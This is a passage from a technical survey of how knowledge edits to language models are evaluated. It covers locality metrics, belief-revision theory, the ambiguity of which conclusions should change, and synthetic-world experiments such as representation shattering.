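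Li and colleagues avoided teacher forcing by comparing whole answers, but their exact-match scoring counts "UK UK UK" and "France" as equally wrong. A better way to score conclusions would be to let the model write freely, judge its first complete answer while accepting other names for the same thing, and separately record whether it later contradicted itself.

### When is an answer unchanged?

Teacher forcing is still common in measures of what an edit leaves unchanged. *KLOD* (2026), which presents a method for protecting unrelated knowledge, feeds in a reference answer and counts how many of the edited model's token predictions match those of the original model. Like Li and colleagues' consistency rates, this compares the edited model with the original, but it only compares predictions made while following an answer that the model might never have written.

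Other studies instead compare the edited model's output with the correct answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that this is worse. They tested Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of the zsRE questions used to check whether unrelated facts survive an edit. Before any edit, its answers matched the dataset's on only about 33% of them. When the right answer was fed in, the model correctly predicted 40.6% of its tokens on questions it could answer and 37.6% on questions it could not. Because this score barely reflects whether the model knows a fact, it can't show whether an edit destroyed that knowledge.

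Their alternative measures how far the model's predictions move. For a question q, let S(q) be the k tokens that the original model considers most likely to come next, and S*(q) the same list after the edit. The overlap is

|S(q) ∩ S*(q)| / k.

With k = 1, this measures only whether the most likely next token stayed the same. A larger k also detects changes among less likely tokens. They also report KL divergence, which compares the full set of probabilities and is zero when nothing has changed.

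These measures detect damage that the older ones miss. Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and weakened the method's protection of other knowledge in steps, by a factor of 10,000 overall. The share of unrelated questions on which the model preferred the old answer to the edit's new one fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the share on which its most likely next token stayed the same fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports the new measures alongside the standard ones.

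This is a good argument for comparing a model with its pre-edit version to find out what an edit disturbed. But a method can score well on the new measures, as it can on a consistency rate, even when most of its edits fail. WISE kept the most likely next token on 97.7% of unrelated questions, more than any other method in the comparison, but only 18.0% of its edits succeeded. The new measures also cover only the first token of the answer, so they can miss a change from "United Kingdom" to "United States".

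A consistency rate measures how much an edit disturbs a model's answers, and a joint score measures how much correct knowledge survives the edit. Li and colleagues needed both to find out whether edits are consistent with the links between facts.

### Unequal starting points

In the 2023 experiments, MEND had the advantage of starting the update phase from a fine-tuned model. The figures that Li and colleagues published allow a rough correction. If E is the share of answers that were right before the edits and C is the consistency rate, the joint score J must lie in the range

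max(0, E + C − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(E, C).

The lower limit assumes that the model changed as many right answers as possible, and the upper limit assumes that it changed its wrong answers first. These ranges are for GPT-2 XL with the same wording and diverse templates, and they also assume that the untouched questions were typical of the rest.

| Method | Right before (%) | Repeated after (%) | Right before and after (%) |
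|---|---|---|---|
| **Unedited specific facts** | | | |
| Fine-tuning | 98.66 | 77.36 | 76.0–77.4 |
| MEND, after fine-tuning | 98.66 | 98.29 | 97.0–98.3 |
| MEMIT | 34.14 | 58.06 | 0–34.1 |
| **Unaffected conclusions** | | | |
| Fine-tuning | 19.99 | 38.44 | 0–20.0 |
| MEND, after fine-tuning | 19.99 | 62.04 | 0–20.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.54 | 94.15 | 0–0.5 |

For the specific facts, the correction confirms that MEND protected existing knowledge better than further fine-tuning did, and the comparison is fair because both started from the same model. MEMIT's 58.06% is compatible with the model still knowing anywhere from none of the facts to about a third of them. For the conclusions, the consistency rates barely measure correct knowledge, and MEMIT's 94.15% falls to at most half a percent after correction.

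A fairer experiment would fine-tune one model on the knowledge set and give every editor a copy of it. The researchers could separately test how well each editor establishes facts by itself.

This problem can go unnoticed even in a carefully matched comparison. Singh restored the original weights after each edit for every method except WISE, so the model edited with WISE answered later questions with many earlier edits still in place.

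### How many edits at once?

The number of edits made at once also affects which methods do well. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT worked best with all its edits in one batch, while their version of fine-tuning worked best with one edit at a time. When Pohl and colleagues put the edits in the prompt, accuracy on two datasets dropped sharply above 64 edits because the text no longer fitted. Since performance changes differently for each method as the number of edits grows, testing only with 20 edits, as Li and colleagues mostly did, doesn't show how the methods compare at other numbers.

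Changing 20 of 24 facts also leaves few unaffected conclusions to check for damage, probably only two of the 12 in each edited version. This figure assumes that Li and colleagues changed both premises of a conclusion together, as their smaller test suggests, where they changed four facts and "hence" two conclusions. With only two unaffected conclusions, the consistency rate for a single version can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If they had instead chosen the 20 facts independently, a version would have only about 0.26 unaffected conclusions on average, and most versions would have none.

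Changing the two premises of one conclusion would leave eleven other conclusions to check. Running the test with two, eight and twenty edited facts would show whether a method fails to follow the rule or can't handle many edits.

### Margins of error

Each update rate for conclusions is based on 33,180 answers, from ten changed conclusions in each of three versions of 1,106 knowledge sets. If these answers were independent, the standard error of fine-tuned GPT-2 XL's 9.70% rate would be only 0.16 percentage points, and its lead of 1.05 points over random guessing would be more than six standard errors.

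But the answers are not independent. All three versions of a knowledge set start from the same established model and use the same rule, names and question templates. If the model failed to learn that rule, it will probably fail in all three. The effect on the error depends on m, the number of answers per set, and on ρ, the correlation between answers from the same set. The variance grows by a factor of

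1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is 30. Nobody has published ρ for this dataset, but if it were 0.2, the factor would be 6.8 and the standard error would rise to 0.42 points. The lead over guessing would shrink to two and a half standard errors. If ρ were 0.5, the lead would be about 1.6 standard errors, and there would be little reason to believe the model did better than guessing.

Researchers can avoid estimating ρ by combining all three versions of each knowledge set into one score and calculating the error from the spread of the 1,106 scores. To compare two methods, they should first subtract one method's score from the other's within each set, so that differences in difficulty between sets cancel out. A bootstrap also works if it resamples whole knowledge sets rather than single answers. The dataset has only about 530 rules, so about two knowledge sets share each rule, and researchers should resample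 by rule to support a claim about how models handle rules in general.

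## Which conclusions ought to change after an edit?

An update rate needs a right answer for every conclusion, and an edit often leaves that answer open. When Li and colleagues move Franklin to London, they expect the model to answer that he is from the UK. The answer looks obvious, but it rests on choices that logic doesn't make. Suppose a model accepts all of these statements:

- Franklin is from London (the new fact).
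- London is in the UK.
- If a person is from a city, and the city is in a country, then the person is from that country.
- Franklin is from the USA (the old conclusion).
- Nobody is from two countries.

These statements can't all be true. If the model keeps the new fact and the last statement, it can remove the contradiction in any of three ways. It can drop the old conclusion, which the test rewards. It can drop the other premise and take this London to be the one in Kentucky. Or it can drop the rule and treat Franklin as an American who comes from London.

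### What the theory of belief revision demands

The dominant theory of rational belief change is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists its basic requirements. K is the set of everything an agent believes, and Cn(K) is everything that follows from K. K+p adds a statement p to K without removing anything, so K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}). Revision, K∗p, adds p and removes old beliefs where necessary.

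| Postulate | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The new beliefs include all their own consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The agent accepts p |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | The agent adds nothing that doesn't follow from K and p |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If p contradicts nothing, the agent removes nothing |
| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is | The agent ends up without contradictions |
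| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K∗p = K∗q | Wording makes no difference |

These postulates barely constrain the case that matters for editing, where p contradicts an old belief. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so K+p contains every sentence and Inclusion rules nothing out. Vacuity doesn't apply. The postulates therefore allow all three repairs in the Franklin example. They even allow an agent to forget everything except the new fact and its consequences. A model that learned Franklin's new city and forgot Demi Moore's child could satisfy all six, so Li and colleagues' consistency rates measure something that AGM doesn't require. Logicians have proposed extra postulates to protect unrelated beliefs.

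Gärdenfors suggested choosing between repairs by ranking beliefs by how useful they are and giving up the least useful first. A natural law explains more than a single fact, so it should usually survive, and so should the rule about cities and countries. Dropping "London is in the UK" would also affect conclusions about the country of Turing and everyone else from London, so giving up the old conclusion does the least damage. This ranking supports Li and colleagues' answer, but logic alone does not.

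The right answer also depends on how an agent's beliefs are connected. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote in favour and Bob doesn't, and neither has made a logical mistake. A language model that stored Franklin's city and country separately, and never learned the rule, is in Abe's position, so it fails the test without contradicting anything it has learned.

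### Correcting a mistake and recording a change

AGM suits an agent that is learning more about an unchanging world. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that AGM doesn't suit an agent whose world has changed. They used "revision" to mean correcting beliefs about a static world and "update" to mean recording a change in the world.

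The difference shows up in facts that the new information doesn't cover. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a basket that holds either an apple or a banana, but not both. The new information is that it holds no banana.

| Possible contents at first | The basket never held a banana (revision) | Someone took out the banana, if there was one (update) |
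|---|---|---|
| An apple | An apple | An apple |
| A banana | Impossible | Nothing |
| **Is there an apple?** | **Yes** | **Unknown** |

Revision discards the possibilities that conflict with the new information. Update keeps each possibility and changes it only as much as the new information requires, so a possibility in which the basket held a banana becomes one in which it is empty. In this example, update violates the Vacuity postulate because "no banana" is consistent with the agent's old beliefs, yet simply adding it to them would give the wrong answer.

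Attaching a time to each statement avoids much of the trouble, because "there was no banana at noon" never stops being true. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, Friedman and Halpern point out that revision can work in a changing world as long as the statements keep the same truth value. But it isn't always clear from the new information whether revision or update is appropriate. In an example from *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates*, a reasoner who must accept that the bird Tweety has a broken wing may have learned of a recent injury, or may have been wrong about the wing all along.

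Li and colleagues' examples include both corrections and changes in the world. The edit that changes Franklin's origin to London reads as a correction, since where someone comes from doesn't normally change. Tim Cook's replacement of Steve Jobs at Apple is a change in the world. They apply Dalal's principles to both, but those principles belong to the theory of revision, which deals with corrections. The distinction affects scoring when a test includes questions about the past. A model should still name Jobs as the head of Apple in 2005 if Cook replaced him, but not if "Jobs" was an error.

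Editing methods are very bad at preserving facts about the past. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built ATOKE, a dataset of 8,820 series of facts in which every fact has a start and an end year, such as Barack Obama's presidency from 2009 to 2017. For each series, they found the most recent fact that GPT-J could recall, edited in the next one with its dates, and asked about both periods. They also tested a remedy, METO, which edits in the old fact along with the new one and trains the model to give the dates. These are the percentages of correct answers after one edit, for questions that state the years.

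| Method | New fact | Old fact | New fact, with METO | Old fact, with METO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 5.73 | 0.06 | 2.80 | 3.38 |
| MEND | 80.47 | 1.73 | 83.26 | 30.14 |
| ROME | 99.99 | 2.41 | 99.95 | 20.25 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 2.22 | 86.40 | 30.31 |

ROME taught the model nearly every new fact but erased nearly every old one. It probably erased the old facts because it ties the new answer to the subject, "United States", so a year elsewhere in the question may have little effect on which name the model gives. The usual tests of reliability, generality and locality wouldn't detect the loss, because none of them includes a question about who held the office before.

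METO helps, but even with it the models lost about 70 to 80% of the old facts, and more with constrained fine-tuning, which hardly worked at all. Questions about the "previous" holder that gave no years were even harder, and ROME scored 1.56% on them without METO and 16.29% with it. GPT-J is an old model, and the dataset covers only 13 relations. But whatever the model or dataset, a test that treats any sign of the old answer as a failed edit would penalise a model for correctly recalling what used to be true.

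### Edits that leave the answer open

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) list twelve problems with treating editing as rational belief revision, several of which concern what the right answer is after an edit. They also test editing in an artificial world where the right probabilities can be calculated.

The same evidence can support different conclusions for agents with different background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple seems to count as evidence that all ravens are black. Seeing the apple proves the claim if it is the only object in the world that someone hasn't yet seen and every raven so far was black, but it is almost no evidence if billions of objects remain. Whether a strong conclusion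 is rational therefore depends on how many objects the agent thinks there are.

An edited model may reach an odd conclusion by reasoning sensibly from an odd premise. If a model places London in Canada, it should conclude that Franklin is Canadian. Li and colleagues' protocol can handle this case because it also tests the model on the premises. Their backward-chaining program already derives a conclusion from the edited model's own answers, so researchers could score the model's direct answer against that conclusion as well as against the official one. For fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the two scores could differ only on the roughly 23% of changed conclusions where backward chaining missed the official answer.

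A harder problem is that an edit can be true in many ways. If a model learns that Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they may both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, we can't tell where the prime minister lives instead. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but often it isn't clear which world that is. Li and colleagues avoid the worst of this ambiguity by always supplying a replacement. They tell the model that Franklin is from London, never just that he isn't from New York. With only the negative fact, the rule would give no new country, and the model couldn't tell whether he should remain American.

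Edits also come without a source. A person told that the Space Needle is in London would want to know who said so and might reasonably refuse to believe it, but an editing test counts refusal as failure. Hase and colleagues point out that developers want a model both to accept corrections from people it can trust and to resist false claims from users. Test designers have to specify which of these situations a test represents before they can score a model that declines an edit.

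Many facts make others more or less likely without determining whether they are true. If biologists discover a new species and classify it as a vertebrate, that should change the probability that it is venomous, but few people could say by how much. Experts may disagree, and averaging their estimates can misrepresent them by producing a figure that none of them gave, such as 50% when half say 10% and half say 90%.

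### Saying what stays fixed

Li and colleagues defend their rules by arguing that a knowledge base should follow whatever rules its user supplies, which is a good reply to much of this. On that view, the old conclusion must go because the user's rule requires it, whatever a perfectly rational agent would believe. But the reply works only for conclusions that the rule covers, and only if the model treats the rule as binding rather than weighing it against everything else it has learned.

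Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, make the choice explicit. They call the old beliefs that stay true throughout an edit its deduction anchor. Let K be the old knowledge, E the edit, A the anchor, and B(X) everything that follows from X. The edit then reaches everything in B(A ∪ E). The old beliefs it removes are

D = {p ∈ K : ¬p ∈ B(A ∪ E)},

and the new knowledge is

K′ = B((K \ D) ∪ E).

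In the Franklin example, suppose the anchor contains the rule, the facts that London is in the UK and New York is in the USA, and the statement that nobody is from two countries. Adding that Franklin is from London then implies that he is from the UK, so he isn't from the USA and therefore isn't from New York. The statements that he is from New York and that he is from the USA both go into D.

If the anchor is badly chosen, the consequences of an edit are either impossible to derive or contradictory. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo. With an empty anchor, the model can't conclude that the tower is in Japan, because the anchor doesn't include the fact that Tokyo is in Japan. If the anchor keeps every old belief that doesn't directly contradict the edit, it contains both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "the Eiffel Tower is in France". Combined with the edit, the first belief implies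 that the tower is in Japan, and the second implies that Tokyo is in France. Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that neither extreme works for edits of this kind, and they say that the design of RippleEdits takes the second approach.

RippleEdits relies on choices about which facts should change after an edit. Cohen and colleagues wrote its rules by hand. Under one rule, if an edit makes two people siblings, the first person's mother changes to match the second's. Changing the second person's mother instead would be just as consistent, and the two might also be half-siblings who share only a father.

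Liu, Yu and colleagues propose replacing the bare fact with a short account of an event. They used GPT-3.5 to rewrite 15,157 edits from CounterFact this way, after removing about 7,000 that the model classified as impossible. In one example, the musician Toko Yasuda plays the violin professionally until 2023, discovers the piano in 2024, and prepares for a solo concert in 2025. The account makes clear that she changed instruments and that the old fact wasn't a mistake, so an edited model should retain the fact that she used to be a violinist. Each event comes with five questions, including one that the account doesn't answer, such as how many hours a day she practises. The correct answer to that question is "I don't know".

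This was difficult for Llama-2-7B-chat, which Liu, Yu and colleagues tested on 500 events. An automatic score from 0 to 1 measured how well each answer agreed with the event. With one event at a time, the unedited model scored 0.347 on the answerable questions, ROME 0.344 and MEMIT 0.342. Putting the event in the prompt raised the score to 0.739. The researchers' own method, Self-Edit, scored 0.523. It has the model write questions about the event, answer them with the account of the event in its prompt, and then train on the results. But the Self-Edit model said "I don't know" to only 32% of the unanswerable questions, and only 30% of the questions it declined were unanswerable, compared with 20% if it had declined at random. One of the method's published training answers says that Yasuda had played the violin professionally for ten years, which the account never mentions.

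A more detailed account leaves less room for ambiguity, and Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that complex questions will need very detailed accounts. But a detailed account may also contain the answers. In the Yasuda example, the account states the answers to all four answerable questions, so a model can get them right by remembering the text, without drawing any conclusion. A test of rule-following should use an account that specifies the premises but leaves out the conclusion.

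### Rules that are only likely to hold

Li and colleagues kept rules whose conclusions their annotators judged to be only likely. The right answer is clear if the user specifies that such a rule always holds, but if the model treats the rule as a strong tendency, the old answer may be better.

The real Franklin Roosevelt was president of the USA, and the constitution requires presidents to be natural-born citizens. Suppose everything else a model has learned favours the USA over the UK by 20 to 1, and learning he is from London favours the UK by 9 to 1. If the two sets of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 20 to 9 in favour of the USA, a probability of about 69%. The model should keep its old answer, but that answer would be marked wrong on the test. Using invented people avoids this problem because the model has no other evidence about them.

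Automatic rule mining makes the quality of rules a more serious concern. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues write their mined rule about spouses as

spouse(X, Y) and citizenship(X, Z) ⇒ nationality(Y, Z).

After the edit that makes Valerie Hobson Australian, the benchmark's correct answer is that her husband is Australian too. This is hard to defend. If Hobson had taken Australian citizenship, her husband's wouldn't have changed with it. If she had been Australian all along, that would be slight evidence that he was too, but there is far better evidence that he was British. (Her second husband, John Profumo, was a minister in the British government.) If citizenship and nationality mean the same thing, the rule also works in reverse, so her husband's being British implies that Hobson is British and the edit is false. The sensible response is to treat the couple as an exception to the rule, but the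 benchmark scores that as a failure.

Spouses usually share a nationality because people tend to marry within their own country, but this pattern doesn't predict what happens when one spouse's citizenship changes. Someone who came from London, however, would necessarily come from the UK. Li and colleagues' annotators judged only whether the premises supported the conclusion. Researchers could also ask annotators whether changing the premise would change the conclusion, and tell them whether the edit corrects an error or reflects a change in the world. If the annotators can't agree, the test shouldn't require a single answer.

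In all three published samples from Moteu Ngoli and colleagues' benchmark, the rule has nothing to do with the question, a problem that no theory of belief revision could fix. Besides the thumbnail sample, there are two whose rules infer from who influenced whom that one thing is the "primary topic" of another, while their questions ask where Carl Sagan studied and what his occupation was. The cause seems to be the selection step, which accepts any rule that shares a relation with the facts about a question, even if the edited fact is not one of the rule's premises. The scores beside the samples, such as 0.98, measure confidence in the answer, not in the rule. One sample also wrongly lists Cornell University, where Sagan taught, as the place where he studied. He studied at the University of Chicago.

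Moteu Ngoli and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of two existing datasets and kept those for which they could find entities in the database, which left 831 from MLaKE and 961 from MQuAKE. They tested ROME and constrained fine-tuning on three sizes of GPT-2. They also tested Knowledge Neurons, which finds and alters individual neurons associated with a fact, on the largest model. The table shows some of their exact-match scores, in percent.

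| Method and model | MLaKE, edited facts | MLaKE, consequences | MQuAKE, edited facts | MQuAKE, consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 medium | 7.57 | 3.56 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME, GPT-2 large | 2.68 | 2.61 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 medium | 1.83 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 large | 7.45 | 0.12 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 0.0 | 6.54 | 3.44 | 10.23 |

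Moteu Ngoli and colleagues conclude that existing methods can insert facts accurately but often fail to carry them through to their consequences, with a gap of up to 24 points. Their scores don't support the claim that the methods insert facts accurately. ROME and fine-tuning got none of the edited MQuAKE facts exactly right at any model size. The 24-point gap is in the more lenient F1 score, where fine-tuned GPT-2 large scored only 24.58 on edited facts and 0.45 on consequences. ROME scores close to 100% on edited facts in other studies, so either the edits mostly failed here or the scoring didn't recognise correct answers. In either case, we can't tell from the low scores on consequences whether edits spread.

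The strangest results are for Knowledge Neurons, which did better on the consequences of edits than on the edits themselves. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take this as a sign that the method generalises well, but a simpler explanation is that many of the questions don't depend on the edits. The published procedure generates questions using the mined rules and facts from the original database, with no step that inserts the edited fact, so a model could answer correctly from what it knew before the edit. Testing unedited GPT-2 XL on the same questions would show how many it could already answer.

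## What happens when everything the model was taught is known?

Nobody can list what text about cities and countries GPT-2 XL or BART had been trained on before Li and colleagues began their test, and the right answer after an edit to a real fact is often disputed. Researchers can reduce both problems by inventing a world, writing every sentence about it, and training a model on that text from random weights. They then know which conclusions were in the training text and which the model had to infer. If they designed the world well, they also know what should change after an edit.

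### A world with a calculated right answer

Hase and colleagues followed their list of objections to knowledge editing with a test like this. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens of text in a simple artificial language, with sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". The facts use ten relations in five pairs, and in each pair the value of the first relation makes some values of the second more likely.

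| First property | Dependent property |
|---|---|
| Educated at | Occupation |
| Place of birth | Citizenship |
| Position | Sports team |
| Sport | Time zone |
| Type of thing | Country |

The second pair is close to the Franklin rule, except that birthplace makes a citizenship likely, not certain. About a fifth of the facts depend on another known fact in this way, and the model can only memorise the rest.

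The training text is deliberately noisy. It has ten plain sentences for each pair of subject and relation. At least six give the main answer, and the others may give a different one. The text also includes sentences with "and", "or" and "not", and sentences that call a statement true or false. After being trained on the text for five passes, a transformer with 83 million weights gave the main answer for more than 90% of the facts.

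To find the right belief after an edit, Hase and colleagues used a Bayesian model that counts sentences. Suppose N sentences state a subject's value for some relation, n of them give the object o, and there are K possible objects. Then

P(o) = (1 + n) / (K + N).

For a dependent property, the Bayesian model averages over the possible values of the first property:

P(y) = Σ P(y | x) · P(x).

Here y is a value of the dependent property, such as a citizenship, and the sum runs over every value x of the first property, such as a birthplace. P(x) comes from the sentences about this one subject, and P(y | x) comes from all subjects. An edit counts as adding just enough sentences for the new fact to make it at least 95% probable.

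In an invented example with only two cities, seven sentences give Franklin's birthplace as New York and three give it as London. Of people born in New York, 90% are American and 10% British. Of people born in London, 20% are American and 80% British. Editing Franklin's birthplace to London takes 148 extra sentences.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Born in New York | 8/12 = 67% | 8/160 = 5% |
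| Born in London | 4/12 = 33% | 152/160 = 95% |
| American | 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 67% | 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23.5% |
| British | 33% | 76.5% |

The most likely citizenship changes from American to British, although the edit mentions only the city. The Bayesian model also gives a probability, so the test can handle rules that are only likely to hold. Li and colleagues had to treat such rules as certain because they scored answers by exact match.

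Hase and colleagues edited the language model by fine-tuning a small change to its feed-forward weights. The change had the same mathematical form as ROME's. These are the results, in percent, for edits that should have changed the most likely dependent answer.

| Question | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 90 | 100 |
| Dependent fact, same subject | 97 | 1 |
| Same relation, another subject | 91 | 90 |
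| Dependent relation, another subject | 98 | 98 |

By the older standards this is a nearly perfect editor. It made every change and barely touched other subjects, but it got almost none of the dependent facts right. Across all the test cases, accuracy on the dependent question fell only from 93% to 76%, which looks much milder because most of those edits should have left the answer alone. (About half of all the edits just repeated what the training text already said.)

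The edited model didn't even connect two versions of the same statement. After an edit about where the writer Grace Stone Coates studied, it gave the new school a high probability, but when "is" was added to the end of the same sentence, it didn't give a high probability to "true" as the next word. The average gap between those two probabilities grew from 0.38 to 0.53 across the cases in the table.

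### Had the model simply stored the dependent facts?

The model had probably memorised the dependent facts. The training text stated each one directly ten times, like the other facts, so a model could score 97% by memorisation alone. The experiment didn't hold back any dependent facts to test whether the model could work them out.

A result in the appendix supports the same conclusion. Hase and colleagues separately tested edits that corrected facts the model had failed to learn. Before these edits, the model got 0% of the first facts right and 100% of the second facts about the same subjects. The model in the earlier worked example similarly put Turing in the wrong city but the right country. Some of the second facts may not have depended on the first, but a model that derived occupations from schools should have got some occupations wrong when it had the schools wrong.

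The standard is also harsher than it looks. When the Bayesian model predicts Franklin's citizenship, it uses sentences about his citizenship only as evidence about people born in the same city, never as evidence about Franklin himself. Suppose eight of the ten sentences on the subject call him American. Someone who counted them would put the probability at (1 + 8)/(2 + 10) = 75% and would not change it when his birthplace changed. The Bayesian model is right about this invented world, because the program that wrote the text drew citizenships from birthplaces. But memorising the direct sentences predicts the training text just as well, so the language model had little to gain from learning the link. The 1% is good evidence that edits don't change conclusions the model has stored, but weak evidence about a model that has learned a rule.

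In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) check whether a model stores facts it could derive by measuring how much room they take up. They trained models with 31 million weights on meaningless tokens. With six independent facts per subject, a model could learn about 120,000 subjects at 95% accuracy. In a second dataset, every fact had a consequence. For example, if Mary works at Acme and Acme is in Springfield, then Mary lives in Springfield. The training text included all three kinds of statement. A model that derived where people live would need to store only 2,400 extra facts about places like Acme, so the number of subjects it could learn should have barely changed. Instead, that number fell by a third, to about 80,000. When they edited Mary's employer, the model learned the new employer but almost never updated where she lives.

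In a third world, two relations always had matching values, either both 0 or both 1. A ROME edit to the first relation also changed the second 90% of the time, which is much better, though one edit in ten still left them mismatched. But two relations that never differ are close to being one relation with two names, so an editor that alters whatever they share will alter both. I would not count this as following a rule from premises to a conclusion.

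### Circles with missing pieces

Researchers can tell that a model has learned a structure only if they leave parts of it out of the training data. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) did this with three circles, each containing the same 2,048 numbered entities in its own random order. Each circle has eight relations, which link an entity to the neighbours one to four steps away in either direction, making 24 relations in all. The training text consists of walks around the circles, in which an entity and a relation lead to the next entity. Some moves combine two relations, such as two steps clockwise in one circle and then three anticlockwise in another.

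Many if-then rules hold for the circles, but no sentence states them. If B is one step clockwise from A, then A is one step anticlockwise from B. If C is also one step clockwise from B, then C is two steps clockwise from A. The researchers left one direction out of the training text for about two thirds of the pairs of matching facts. They held back single facts, never a whole relation, so the text still contained other examples of "one step anticlockwise". They also held back some combinations of two relations. These are the percentages of right answers before any edit.

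| Circle | Facts seen in training | Held-out reverse facts | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 98.34 | 98.16 | 88.15 |
| II | 93.71 | 93.95 | 79.31 |
| III | 99.37 | 99.40 | 93.50 |

Random guessing would score about 0.05%. The model had some indirect clues, because a held-out reverse fact could still occur as the unstated middle of a two-step move, but it never saw the answer written down. The result provides the evidence of learned structure that the 2023 experiments lacked, and it contrasts sharply with GPT-3's reversal failures.

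The model is also too small to have achieved this by memorising every fact separately. It has two layers and represents each entity with 24 numbers, for a total of about 64,000 weights by my count. Storing 49,152 single-step facts separately, each with 2,048 possible answers, would take about 540,000 bits, or more than eight bits per weight. Iofinova and Alistarh cite an estimate that models store about 3.6 bits per weight. When the researchers plotted the model's internal states for one relation, the entities lay on a ring in the right order.

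### One edit can ruin all three circles

Nishi and colleagues made corrective edits, which fix facts the model got wrong, and counterfactual edits, which replace a correct answer with an entity one to four places away in the circle. They call the number of places the edit's distance. One circle contained the edited fact, the editing method used facts from a second to limit the damage, and the third was not used in the edit.

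With ROME, one corrective edit lowered recall by about 22 percentage points on average in each of the three circles, and by about 30 points on held-out combinations. Counterfactual edits lowered it by about 2 points at distance 1, 67 at distance 2 and 75 to 78 at distance 4. The researchers repeated the test with MEMIT and with AlphaEdit and PMET, two later methods that also compute changes to feed-forward weights. These are the losses in recall in the third circle, in percentage points.

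| Method | Corrective edit | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 4 | Distortion at distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.83 | 1.75 | 67.00 | 77.90 | 28.68 |
| MEMIT | 6.54 | 1.19 | 51.85 | 70.26 | 7.70 |
| AlphaEdit | 3.75 | 0.92 | 47.53 | 66.09 | 6.99 |
| PMET | 2.01 | 0.98 | 43.40 | 52.67 | 6.31 |

The 22-point loss is therefore mostly specific to ROME. Correcting a mistake with PMET caused a loss of about 2 points. But every method did severe damage when a counterfactual edit moved an answer two places or more.

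The last column measures how far the edit moved the entities relative to each other inside the model. Let D be the table of distances between the internal states of every pair of entities before the edit, and D* the same table afterwards. The distortion is

R = ‖D* − D‖ / ‖D‖,

where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. R is zero if every distance stays the same. If two entities swap places, the ring looks just as good but R rises, because the model now has those two in the wrong positions. Under ROME, R was about 1.8 at distance 1 and 28 at distance 4. The researchers call this collapse of the ring representation shattering. For corrective edits with ROME, R and lost accuracy were very closely related, with an r² of 0.905.

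They suggest that shattering causes the loss but say they haven't proved it. A two-layer model's answers come from almost the same states that R measures, so a correlation between R and the loss is to be expected. R doesn't predict the damage well across methods, though. MEMIT distorted the distances about a quarter as much as ROME at distance 4 but still lost 70 points, compared with 78 for ROME.

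Nishi and colleagues also looked for the effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose internal states for the months form a ring. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits, such as the claim that the month eight months after January is August, July or June. As the edits moved further from the truth, the ring lost its shape and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. The ring also broke up in Mamba, which has a different architecture. The pattern therefore isn't confined to toy models, but it took 36 edits to one small, tightly connected set of facts, whereas a single edit had been enough in the circles. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the finding when stating its assumptions. Its theory of repeated edits depends on the main directions of a model's internal space staying roughly stable, which it adopts only as a working hypothesis.

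### Where should the displaced entity go?

A counterfactual edit makes the circle inconsistent, and there is more than one way to repair it. Suppose A, B, C and D are consecutive entities, clockwise, on a larger circle, and an edit makes C the next entity after A. B and C could swap places, B could move to the far side of the circle, or A could move between B and C. Each repair gives a complete circle that agrees with the edit, but each puts a different entity after B.

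The ambiguity hardly matters for this experiment. Moving one entity is always enough to accommodate the edit, and it changes at most 48 of the circle's 16,384 facts: the entity's own eight and up to 40 whose steps cross its old or new position. Whichever such repair the researchers took as correct, the score would change by at most 0.3 percentage points, whereas ROME lost 78 points in the edited circle. In the other two circles, nothing should have changed. Corrective edits aren't ambiguous either, since the rest of the circle already implies the new answer.

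The ambiguity matters for the question of rules because those 48 facts are the conclusions that should follow from the edit, and an average over a whole circle can't show whether the model updated any of them. Nishi and colleagues showed that their model had learned a structure and that editing could wreck it, but they did not measure how often the model updated such conclusions after an edit.

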